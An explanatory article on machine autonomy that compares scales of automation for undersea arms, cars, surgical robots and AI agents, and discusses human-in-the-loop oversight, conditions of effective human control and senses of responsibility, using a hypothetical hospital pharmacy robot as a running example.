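# Levels of machine autonomy, where humans should keep control, and the UNESCO 2017 framework on responsibility for robots

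## What does it mean to give a machine autonomy?

A machine's autonomy is the extent to which it chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding at the time. People debate how much of a task to hand over to machines, where a person must keep real control, and who is responsible when harm follows. Engineers have proposed scales of autonomy since at least the 1970s, and legislators have more recently made human oversight a legal duty for some systems. In 2017 COMEST, the commission that advises UNESCO on the ethics of science and technology, published a report on robotics that lists who may be responsible for what a robot does. Some disputes among engineers, lawyers and philosophers arise only because they use the same words in different senses.

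### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. A machine has autonomy when it also makes choices about how to do the task. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which is autonomous because it decides when and where to vacuum, whereas an ordinary vacuum cleaner needs its owner to direct it. A washing machine running a set programme automates much of the work of washing clothes but makes almost no choices.

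*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) describes an autonomous system as a machine-based system that, once someone has activated it, can identify and pursue processes towards a goal set by a human deployer "without contemporaneous human input". This rules out human input only while the system is operating, so a machine can be autonomous even if people set its goal, limits and whole program beforehand. It does not have to be intelligent either. Even landmines qualify under the usual broad definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

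Some definitions of autonomy are stricter. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition serves a political aim and covers hardly any machines. The broad sense is better for questions of control and blame, because they arise with crude machines as well as sophisticated ones.

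The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Lundgren and Wood quote, sees no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems, so autonomy is a matter of degree. A machine can also be autonomous in some functions and not in others. A weapon that follows a target a person has already identified is less troubling than one that finds the target itself and then hands over to a person. A single rating of the whole weapon's autonomy would hide this difference.

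### A hospital robot

A hypothetical hospital pharmacy robot receives a doctor's prescription over the hospital's network, takes the medicine from a shelf, measures and labels the doses, locks them in a drawer and drives them to the ward, where a nurse opens the drawer. It has the properties that *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America* (Langman, Capicotto and colleagues, 2021) lists as characteristic of a robot: a designer can program it, it can act physically on its surroundings, and it can operate in a variety of ways.

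One version of the robot runs on fixed rules. Its programmers specified which orders go first, the maximum dose of each medicine, and what to do when a shelf is empty (stop and call the pharmacist). Given the same order, stock and queue, it always does the same thing, and anyone who has the rules can work out in advance what that will be.

The other version learns from the hospital's past orders which wards need which medicines at which hours, and it starts preparing doses before a doctor asks for them. When a product runs out, it packs the substitute that pharmacists accepted in similar cases. Its behavior on any day depends on the records up to the day before, and its programmers cannot fully predict it, which makes it harder to test. Lundgren and Wood think it almost certain that nobody could adequately test a weapon that learns in use, because it may alter its own program.

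Learning is still different from autonomy. The hospital could let the fixed-rule robot work all night with nobody on duty, and make the learning robot wait for a pharmacist to approve every dose. The fixed-rule robot would then have more autonomy.

### Autonomy as self-government

Philosophers use the word "autonomy" differently. For Kant, it meant self-legislation, in which a moral agent determines for itself the principles on which it acts. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this strong autonomy, which includes setting one's own goals and values, and contrasts it with the weak autonomy of engineers, which means choosing how to reach goals set from outside. The learning robot has only weak autonomy, because the hospital decided that patients should get the right medicine on time and the robot finds quicker ways to do that.

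The distinction matters because moral autonomy brings responsibility with it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that in many philosophical traditions, autonomy belongs to persons who determine their own actions. They must therefore justify those actions, and others can hold them responsible. A pharmacy robot with this sort of autonomy could be blamed for what it did. It would also have claims on its owners, unlike a trolley that only finds good routes. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that nobody could ethically throw a morally autonomous household robot in the trash just because they wanted a newer model.

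Lundgren and Wood quote the scholar Heather Roff, who says machine autonomy is "fundamentally different than philosophical or moral autonomy", and add that machines execute processes and do not make decisions in any morally relevant sense. Yet they also propose a single sliding scale from mechanical devices to full moral agents, which is hard to reconcile with that distinction. If the difference is one of kind, making a machine more independent does not bring it closer to moral agency, and the scale should measure only how independently it operates. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* likewise treats the boundary between automatism and autonomy as fluid, because learning algorithms depend less on their programmers and users than a coffee machine does. That comparison is correct, but this independence does not bring the algorithms any closer to self-legislation.

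### Capability, permission and use

The phrase "a highly autonomous system" may refer to what a machine can do, what its owners permit it to do or what it does in practice, which are separate facts. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates systems of AI agents on two five-step scales, one for technical ability and one for the autonomy that an organisation allows. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal over several steps. The paper comes from ExxonMobil, and one of its examples is a system for oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. The system queries databases, interprets engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. By the company's own rating it could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise. Nobody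 can check its findings against an independent record or undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

The company rated its own product, but its reasoning does not depend on those ratings. It treats autonomy as something people grant after weighing the consequences of an error. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly treats autonomy as a design decision.

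Australia's Robodebt scheme used a far less capable machine than the oil-field system, which can read a technical drawing, but gave it more freedom to affect people's lives. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax-office income data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and when the two differed, it often produced a debt notice without adequate human review. Comparing two figures is a very simple task for a computer, and the comparison cannot show why the figures differ.

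A system can also have more autonomy in practice than it has permission for. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, an algorithm that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the recommendation, so a tool permitted only to advise came close to deciding. The EDPS gives no rate of agreement, and agreement alone would be weak evidence that the tool was in effect deciding, since officers may follow a tool because it is right. Even so, the EDPS gives sound practical advice that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

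### In, on and out of the loop

A common description places the person in, on or out of a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. In the pharmacy, a pharmacist would press a key before each dose leaves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The pharmacist would follow the deliveries on a screen beside a stop button. With the human out of the loop, no person approves or watches the action in time to change it. The pharmacist would read the night's log in the morning.

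Baum and Laux (2026) define the distinction causally in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is on the loop if the process always produces a decision when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person could prevent, modify or override that decision. A person in the loop is part of the process, which produces no decision without their contribution. The pharmacist who watches all night and rightly leaves the robot alone is on the loop because she could have intervened.

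People ordinarily use "human in the loop" more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the term covers some people who only label data. *Humanwashing* (2026) separates a control loop, in which a person's decision normally changes what happens, from an information loop, in which a person only learns what is happening. A nurse whose phone buzzes at every delivery is only in an information loop, like a colleague copied into an email.

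Even in their strict senses, the terms specify a person's position but not how much control the person has. In a 2012 report on armed robots, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to matter. Having a person approve outputs may not give them control either. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises Baum and Laux as arguing that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight at all.

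### Four conditions of control

Substantial human control means that a person has the information, time, competence and power to change the outcome. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns each condition into things an organisation can check. For information, it suggests plain-language reasons for each decision under review and confidence scores from the system. For time, it suggests a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight. For competence, it says operators need knowledge of the field, training on known failures, and periodic tests of how well they decide without the machine. For power, it says they need an override command within easy reach and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

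Poland's public employment service shows how all four can fail even when staff have a formal right to override. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received, and client advisers could change the result. The EDPS reports that the advisers had too many cases and too little training, that the display made a classification hard to assess, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

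Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list different conditions: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They treat time and competence as factors that help or hinder those conditions. A person given a few seconds' warning may not learn what is wrong, and an override button that works for only a split second gives no power to someone who cannot reach it in time. Their last condition, fitting intentions, is missing from the earlier list of information, time, competence and power. A person who has all four may still not want to correct a machine. Robodebt staff, for example, had performance targets that rewarded the volume of notices.

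### Senses of responsibility

Suppose the learning robot packs a substitute that pharmacists have often accepted, and the patient has an allergic reaction to it. The robot's choice, the empty shelf, the past approvals from which the robot learned, and the nurse who handed over the dose all contributed to the injury, so each is causally responsible for it. Causal responsibility does not imply blame, and objects such as machines and shelves can have it.

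Moral responsibility is narrower. Sterz and colleagues ascribe it to someone who had the power to affect the situation, knew enough about it, and could decide on a course of action and follow it through. A pharmacist who saw an allergy warning and had a working stop button meets all three conditions. If the screen showed no warning, she lacked the knowledge. Two parties can be morally responsible for the same harm, for instance the pharmacist and a hospital manager who knew that the warnings were unreliable. There may also be what philosophers call responsibility gaps, where someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions.

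Legal responsibility depends on the law in a given place. It includes liability, the duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Some legal systems impose that duty without fault, so a hospital may have to pay even if none of its staff deserves blame. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their moral definition into the law, because legal definitions vary between areas of law and between countries.

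Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. The head of the pharmacy may owe the patient's family an explanation of how the robot chose the substitute, even if she did nothing wrong and owes them no money. Sterz and colleagues suggest that expecting to have to explain themselves may make supervisors more attentive, but that a supervisor who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand when she has no good explanation ready for overriding it.

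## How have degrees of machine autonomy been classified?

Classifying a person as in, on or out of the loop is too coarse for an engineer who must decide which parts of a job to give to a machine. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale that people still cite. The best-known later scales, for cars and for surgical robots, have six levels each, but the same number means different things on the two scales.

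### Ten levels for an undersea arm

Sheridan and Verplank worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on teleoperators, which are vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching depths at which they risked their lives, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself, so the practical course was to have a computer help the operator. With an experimental arm in their laboratory, an operator could store a short program for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it and pulled. If the resistance was above a set level, the nut was still on the thread and the arm tried again. Otherwise, the arm stopped and returned control to the operator.

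When a person and a computer share a task, neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes it well. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan recalls that he and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. A guide that Paul Fitts published in 1951 had listed what men were better at (improvising, exercising judgment) and what machines were better at (responding quickly, applying great force smoothly). That list helps in assigning each task to either a person or a machine, but it doesn't cover shared tasks.

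The original table ran to three pages. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, condensed it into the list that most people now use:

| Level | Who finds the options? | Who chooses? | Who must consent? | Who learns of it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person | Person already knows |
| 2 | Computer offers all of them | Person | Person | Person already knows |
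| 3 | Computer offers a few | Person | Person | Person already knows |
| 4 | Computer suggests one | Person, who may ignore it | Person | Person already knows |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Person must approve before the computer acts | Person already knows |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Nobody, but the person has a limited time to veto | Person has had notice |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Person, always |
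| 8 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Person, on request |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Person, if the computer selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Nobody |

Suppose a hospital pharmacy has run out of a prescribed product and has to send a substitute. From level 1 to level 4, the pharmacist chooses the substitute, but the computer does more of the searching at each level, until it shows her a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5, a robot packs the substitute when she presses a key. If she is away from her desk, the substitute stays in the pharmacy at level 5, but at level 6 it is sent unless she stops it. This difference separates having a human in the loop from having a human on the loop. From level 7 upwards, she can no longer prevent the delivery, and the levels differ only in what she is told about it.

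The steps between levels therefore differ in kind. Moving from level 5 to level 6 could lead to a patient's death, while moving from level 8 to level 9 changes the reporting. It makes no sense to call a system at level 8 twice as autonomous as one at level 4, or to average the levels of several systems.

Even the order of the levels is open to doubt. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that whoever filters the options may hold more power than whoever chooses among them, even though finding options seems like the lesser job. If the pharmacy's computer, working at level 3, shows only three of eight substitutes and the pharmacist cannot see the other five, the computer has already made most of the decision.

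The condensed list also differs from the 1978 wording, which some later work keeps. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest level of the original as one where the person does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision. In the condensed list, the computer gives no help at all at that level. At the top level, *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) describes a computer that also determines whether to act and may still inform a person, while the computer at the condensed level 10 ignores the person altogether. At level 6, the original gave the person "plenty of time" to stop the action, but the condensed list gives a "restricted time", which could leave a pharmacist with other work to do without real control.

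Johnson and colleagues point out that a restriction in the original table's title was also lost. The title limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied the levels to entire systems. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he and Verplank expected. The undersea arm shows why the restriction matters. Each time the arm pulled at the nut, it tested the resistance and continued without human approval, which would put that step near the top of the scale. But the operator had chosen the nut, written the program and started it, so the job as a whole would rate much lower.

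The scale can still sort existing products. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to 36 papers on software in which a person and a program explore data together. Twenty of the systems offered the user a few options, and the most automated ones acted and then informed the user. None fell into five of the ten levels. One system had a module that offered several options and another that recommended a single next step, so a single program may need two ratings.

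### Four functions instead of one

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided what a machine does into four functions. It acquires information by sensing, sorting and filtering data, analyses that information, for instance by combining several measurements into a forecast, selects an action, and carries it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. An aircraft's ground proximity warning system measures the height and works out the danger without help, but it only recommends a manoeuvre, which the pilot can ignore. Parasuraman and colleagues put its decision-making at level 4.

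The table below shows what this adds, using the two pharmacy robots from the earlier example. The fixed-rule robot works all night with nobody on duty, while the learning robot waits for a pharmacist to approve every dose. The ten levels describe decisions and actions much better than sensing or analysis, so sensing and analysis are rated only as low or high.

| Function | Fixed-rule robot, alone at night | Learning robot, with approval |
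|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: reads prescriptions from the network and checks the shelves | High: also reads the wards' past orders |
| Analysing information | Low: compares each order with fixed limits | High: predicts what the wards will need and which substitutes pharmacists would accept |
| Deciding | Level 8 for ordinary orders, if the pharmacist has to look up the log; it stops and calls her when a shelf is empty | Level 5 |
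| Acting | High: picks, measures, labels, locks and drives | High, after approval |

A single number for each robot would probably come from the row on deciding, which rates the fixed-rule robot 8 and the learning robot 5. These ratings correctly show whether each robot needs human consent, but they don't show how much the pharmacist beside the learning robot depends on an analysis she did not make. If the past orders contain no record of a patient's allergy, the robot may propose a substitute that looks reasonable, and she may approve it. The ratings also don't show what can go wrong after she presses the key to approve, when the robot could still put the wrong label on the right medicine.

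Averaging the four ratings would be worse, because a robot that gathers and analyses all the information but leaves the choice and the packing to a pharmacist could score the same as one that relies only on what she types in, then chooses, packs and delivers without her approval.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers choose a level of automation for each function, which was not the purpose of the 1978 scale. The designer first sets a provisional level based on how it would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, vigilance and skills. The designer then revises it based on how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision. A hospital might accept a high level for a robot that reads shelf labels but reject it for one that changes a prescription.

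Retzer and Niessen (2026), in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, used both the four functions and the ten levels as background for interviews with 20 workers in hospitality, manufacturing and care. They concluded that a robot's autonomy should be tuned to its task and setting, and cited earlier work in which educational robots get more autonomy than robots that dispense medication. The sample is too small to establish what care workers in general want, but the interviews suggest that people who would have to work beside a robot think about particular tasks. A single rating cannot record such preferences, but a model that separates functions can.

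### Who drives, and who watches the road

The scale for cars has a simpler purpose, which is to tell people what their part in the driving is. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published it as standard J3016 in 2014. The edition of April 2021, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems for On-Road Motor Vehicles*, which SAE wrote with the International Organization for Standardization, has six levels:

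| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who is the fallback? | Where may the system run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | In limited conditions |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | In limited conditions |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person, when the system asks | In limited conditions |
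| 4, high | System | System | System | In limited conditions |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a person could reasonably drive |

The fallback is whoever has to respond when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. SAE calls those conditions the operational design domain. They may include road type, weather, time of day and speed. A system that works only in motorway traffic jams on dry days has a narrow domain, whatever its level.

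A car that keeps its distance from the one ahead is at level 1. If it also stays in its lane by itself, it is at level 2, and the driver must still watch the road, even after an hour with nothing to do. Automatic emergency braking leaves a car at level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment.

From level 3 upward, the system is responsible for watching the road. At level 3 the driver may attend to something else but must take over on request, which drivers do not always manage in time. At level 4 the system must bring the car to a safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the side of the road, and no one in the car needs to be able to drive. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive but adds no new task.

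Unlike the ten levels, J3016 does not specify who proposes an action, who can veto it or who is told about it afterwards. This omission is sensible, because a driver has no time to review a list of possible swerves. The standard also covers only driving, not the choice of destination or route, so even a level 5 car goes where its passenger tells it to.

SAE adds several cautions that public discussion tends to omit. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at level 3 in a traffic jam and at level 2 ten minutes later. The level describes what the designers intend the system to do, not how it performs in tests, so a prototype meant to drive itself in a city is a level 4 system even while a test driver sits at the wheel in case it makes a mistake. A higher level does not mean a better product. A shuttle that drives slowly around a fenced campus with nobody at the controls is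 at level 4, while a car that drives itself at speed on a motorway but needs someone to take over on request is at level 3, though the car may have the harder task.

SAE also advises against calling any of these systems "autonomous", partly because in law the word refers to self-government, and grades "driving automation" instead.

The table's columns still leave out how the human and the machine work together. Sheridan and Verplank had distinguished sharing control, in which a person and a computer work on the same task at once, from trading it, in which one hands the task to the other. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the same choice for cars in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. A steering aid that the driver feels as a force on the wheel shares control, while a system that drives until it calls for the driver to take over trades it. The two designs require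 very different kinds of attention from the driver, and measuring how much of the driving the machine does would not show this difference.

### The same numbers in the operating theatre

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a 0 to 5 scale for surgical and other medical robots that resembles the one for cars. At level 0 the robot follows the surgeon's hand movements. At level 1 it gives some guidance, for instance by resisting a movement that would take the instrument into healthy tissue, while the surgeon stays in continuous control. A level 2 robot performs a task by itself once the surgeon has specified it, such as sewing a row of stitches along a line the surgeon has marked. A level 3 robot proposes plans for the task, and the surgeon selects or approves one. At level 4 the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, and at level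 5 it performs an entire operation with no human needed, which Yang and colleagues called science fiction.

Both scales call level 3 "conditional", but in a level 3 car the person steps in when the system requests help, while in a level 3 operation the surgeon approves the plan beforehand. Surgical level 3 is closer to levels 3 to 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer offers options or waits for consent, than to level 3 for cars.

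Suturing can be rated at different levels on different scales. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the driving levels to machines in general, and her example of level 3 is a surgical robot that sutures by itself and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. On the scale of Yang and colleagues, a robot that stitches along a marked line is at level 2. Neither rating is wrong, because both scales use reasonable criteria. Mirsky classifies the robot by when it hands control back, while Yang and colleagues classify it by who planned the stitching.

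Even familiar products can be hard to rate on Mirsky's own scale. She places a grammar checker at level 1 because it changes nothing unless the user approves, but notes that such tools now often correct errors without explicit permission. By her definition that should move them up, yet she keeps them at level 1. She also describes Beer and colleagues' scale of ten levels of robot autonomy, which is based on who senses, who plans and who acts. She thinks most of its levels map clearly onto hers, but that it is mainly about modes of collaboration.

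The driving scale is useful partly because it requires the maker to state a domain, such as "dry motorways below a certain speed", but the surgical scale has no comparable requirement. Patients differ in anatomy, earlier operations and how they bleed, and a surgeon may discover the relevant conditions only after the first incision. However, the surgical levels mark a boundary between medical devices and medical practice that has no close equivalent for cars. Yang and colleagues argued that a robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be practising medicine. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices but does not regulate medical practice, so such a robot would fall partly outside its remit.

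A hospital buying a pharmacy robot advertised as "level 3" would have to ask which scale the seller used, because the term means different things on different scales. The robot might offer a few substitutes for the pharmacist to choose from, run unsupervised until it called her, or plan the night's work and wait for her approval.

### Objections to levels as such

Some critics think the idea of a ladder is mistaken. Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a single line from human control to computer autonomy can represent only cases in which more automation means less control. He calls the ten levels "mind-limiting" and proposes treating human control and computer automation as separate dimensions, with designers aiming for a high degree of both. For example, a pharmacy robot could do all the picking and measuring while the pharmacist could still see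 each dose being prepared and redirect the robot at any time. On a single line, that robot would fall somewhere in the middle, next to one that does half the work and gives the pharmacist half the control.

Shneiderman's proposal works better for some tasks than for others, because human control takes time. In emergency braking, a driver who performs the first two functions, noticing the obstacle and considering the options, finishes too late to brake. For the pharmacy, where minutes are usually available, his objection to the single line is convincing.

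Johnson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating two senses of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do the task without help, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. They consider a machine that finds options, selects one, acts and reports, but does each of these only when a person requests or approves it. This machine is entirely self-sufficient and has no self-direction, but its position at about level 6 of 10 makes it look half autonomous, which is inaccurate in both senses.

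They also note that autonomy depends on how broadly the task is defined. The vehicles in the Urban Challenge, a driverless car race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, were fully autonomous on the course but could not have gone to the shop for groceries. Some that failed the course could still follow an empty road, and would count as fully autonomous if that were the whole task. If the task is defined narrowly enough, almost any machine reaches the top of the scale. J3016 partly answers this objection, because a driving level means little until the maker states the operational design domain. The ten levels have no such requirement when people apply them beyond a single decision.

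Experiments can test whether the middle of a scale is a sensible compromise. Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested several divisions of labour between a person and a computer in a simulated control task (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999). They found that generating options jointly led to worse results than having either the person or the computer generate them alone, so a designer who moved one step along the scale to balance the two would have reduced performance.

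That result comes from a laboratory task, and Kaber himself later questioned how widely such models apply. Replying to him, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of levels based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real operating environments. This makes the experiment a weaker guide to settings such as hospitals. It also weakens the scales, because a designer who picks a level hoping to affect the operator in a particular way relies on the same kind of model.

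A system's level of autonomy is also not a measure of its danger. A robot vacuum cleaner can run all day unsupervised and do little harm, while a surgeon could kill a patient with a level 0 robot that copies every movement of the hand. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates the risks of AI agents on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, whether anyone can undo an action and how many people it could affect. It averages the ratings, but a single high rating puts the system in the top tier of risk whatever the average. An agent that needs approval for every action can therefore count as high-risk because its actions are irreversible. The framework also puts every fully autonomous agent in the top tier, however harmless its work, which makes sense as a precaution but treats a high level of autonomy as if it were itself a danger.

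A machine's level of autonomy is also separate from its competence. Two cars at level 2 could differ greatly in how well they keep to a lane in heavy rain, because their shared level means only that the driver has to watch in both.

### The Defense Science Board's criticism and the case for a shared vocabulary

The best-known official criticism of levels of autonomy is in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The board reviewed studies of levels that the department had funded and found them of little help to designers. It thought that levels focused attention on the computer rather than on what the computer and its operators achieved together. It also thought that levels wrongly implied that engineers could design a vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission.

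A military drone is hard to assign to a single level of autonomy. It may take off and hold its course by itself, but need an analyst to interpret its camera footage and an officer's order before it acts on it. The right division of tasks between people and the computer may also change if the drone loses its radio link. The Board recommended that the department replace levels with a framework that specifies which cognitive tasks people do and which the computer does, allows this division to vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the people involved, and makes the trade-offs explicit.

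Johnson and colleagues had made a related proposal a year earlier. They took one level of the 1978 table, which listed what the person and the computer each do, and added two columns for what each needs from the other. For example, a person approving an action needs the reasoning behind it and some indication of how confident the system is. The computer needs her approval and any limits she wants to set. While doing this, they noticed that level 6 is supposed to give the human enough time to stop the action, but the list of functions contains no stop function. A designer working only from the level number would have had no reason to check for one.

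Such descriptions are long, which is the main argument for keeping levels. Legislators have to write rules for products that do not exist yet, and buyers have to compare offers from firms that would otherwise each describe their machines differently. Liu and colleagues point to J3016 as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice in a safety-critical field. J3016 is a good example but an unusually favourable case, because most adults understand driving, the division of roles is much the same from one car to another, and each level implies something definite about what the person at the wheel has to do.

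The Board and the defenders of levels disagree partly because they have different uses in mind. The Board was concerned with how to design a system, and Sheridan agrees that the ten levels were no guide to that. A regulator can find out from a driving level whether the driver may read a newspaper, without learning how the car recognises a cyclist. Problems arise when a buyer or an official treats the level as a measure of safety, or when a maker uses it to show that a product is more advanced than a rival's. A contract for the pharmacy robot could name a level for convenience, but it would also have to state who approves a substitute, how many minutes that person has to answer, and what the robot does if they don't.

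## How are the levels drawn for AI agents?

The driving levels depend on a familiar task and a stated operational design domain, and an AI agent rarely has either. Its user may set the task in a sentence, and its working conditions include everything it can reach through its tools. Tools are functions that let the agent act on other software, such as by searching the web or running a command.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. To qualify, a product had to pursue high-level objectives (such as "make money"), cope with under-specified instructions and make at least three tool calls without help. The index includes Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, because it can do general-purpose work by writing and running code. An operational design domain for such a product would have to cover most of what a person can do at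 a computer.

An agent's tools can also change after it is deployed, whereas a car usually keeps its original brakes and steering. If a company connects a coding agent to its customer database, the agent still uses the same model and may ask for approval just as often, but it can now destroy customer records. Liu and colleagues therefore tell organisations to reassess the risk whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change.

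Agents also call other agents. Zheng and colleagues describe a system at ExxonMobil that finds and repairs gaps in the company's data. One component detects a gap, another reads the logs to find the cause, and a third starts the repair job, while a supervising agent passes work between them. Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system as more capable than any of its parts, because only the whole system can pursue a goal such as "find and fix data gaps". A person who approves the supervising agent's request may never see what that agent asked the other components to do.

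Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that there is no agreed definition of an agent. They cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over. Users also hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues avoid having to define the task by asking what the user does. Each of their five levels gives the user a different role:

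| Level and role | Who plans? | Who acts? | How can the user intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | User, perhaps with suggestions from the agent | User; the agent helps on request or after approval | Controls the whole workflow at all times |
| 2, collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Edits the plan and the agent's work, or takes over any part |
| 3, consultant | Agent, after asking for the user's views | Agent | Pauses the agent, comments and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
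| 4, approver | Agent | Agent | Answers when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action |
| 5, observer | Agent | Agent | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

In the example used to illustrate the levels, the agent has the same model, tools and computer throughout and always receives the same request: to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. A user acting as an operator does the research and clicks to get a summary or a suggested search query from the agent. A collaborator might leave the reports to the agent, keep the data analysis, and decide what to do when the agent reaches a paywall. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and on which literature deserves a closer look. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs something such as a login or confirmation of the format it has chosen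 for the report. An observer receives the finished report.

The observer is on the loop because she can stop the agent, but she cannot correct it. If she sees it misread one dataset, she must either accept the mistake or shut down the whole job.

An agent that asks permission for everything is hard to assign to a level. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 agent systems in commercial use, most of which ask the user before every command or call. Feng and colleagues write that even a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, which suggests level 1. But if the agent made the plan and the user only answers yes or no, the user is an approver, which is level 4. Other systems in the comparison run freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and ask only before acting outside it. These fit level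 4 much better.

Level 4 also requires the agent to identify which actions are consequential enough to need consent. Feng and colleagues leave open how it would do this and how to stop approvers from agreeing to everything.

### Certificates and assisted tests

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certifier could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company. The developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at level 3, for example, and no higher. The certifier would run private tests and, if satisfied, issue a digital certificate that other developers and agents could read. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts,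 tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool for editing databases would have to renew it.

Certificates could help in combining agents. A group made up only of level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or audit. Certificates could also improve companies' safety frameworks, some of which treat a model as more dangerous if it can complete a certain task alone. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money only after a user clicks to approve may be about as risky as one that earns it unaided.

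The proposal suits products with a fixed design better than those whose users set the level of autonomy. In Claude Code, for example, a user can change the permission mode with a keyboard shortcut. A certifier would have to test such a product in its most permissive mode, so readers would learn little from the certificate about how most people use it.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a standby user, who may be a person or another AI system, approves or rejects its actions in the next round. In later rounds the user gives advice and then works alongside the agent, until it reaches the required rate. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach that rate.

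This test is hard to reconcile with their own view that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The same agent may need more help and drop a level if the evaluator raises the required success rate from 80% to 95%, or rise to level 5 if the tasks are easier. An agent designed to invite comments but not wait for them could also pass the test without help and be rated level 5, even if its users normally act as consultants. A certificate has to limit what an agent does on its own, but the test measures how much help it needs.

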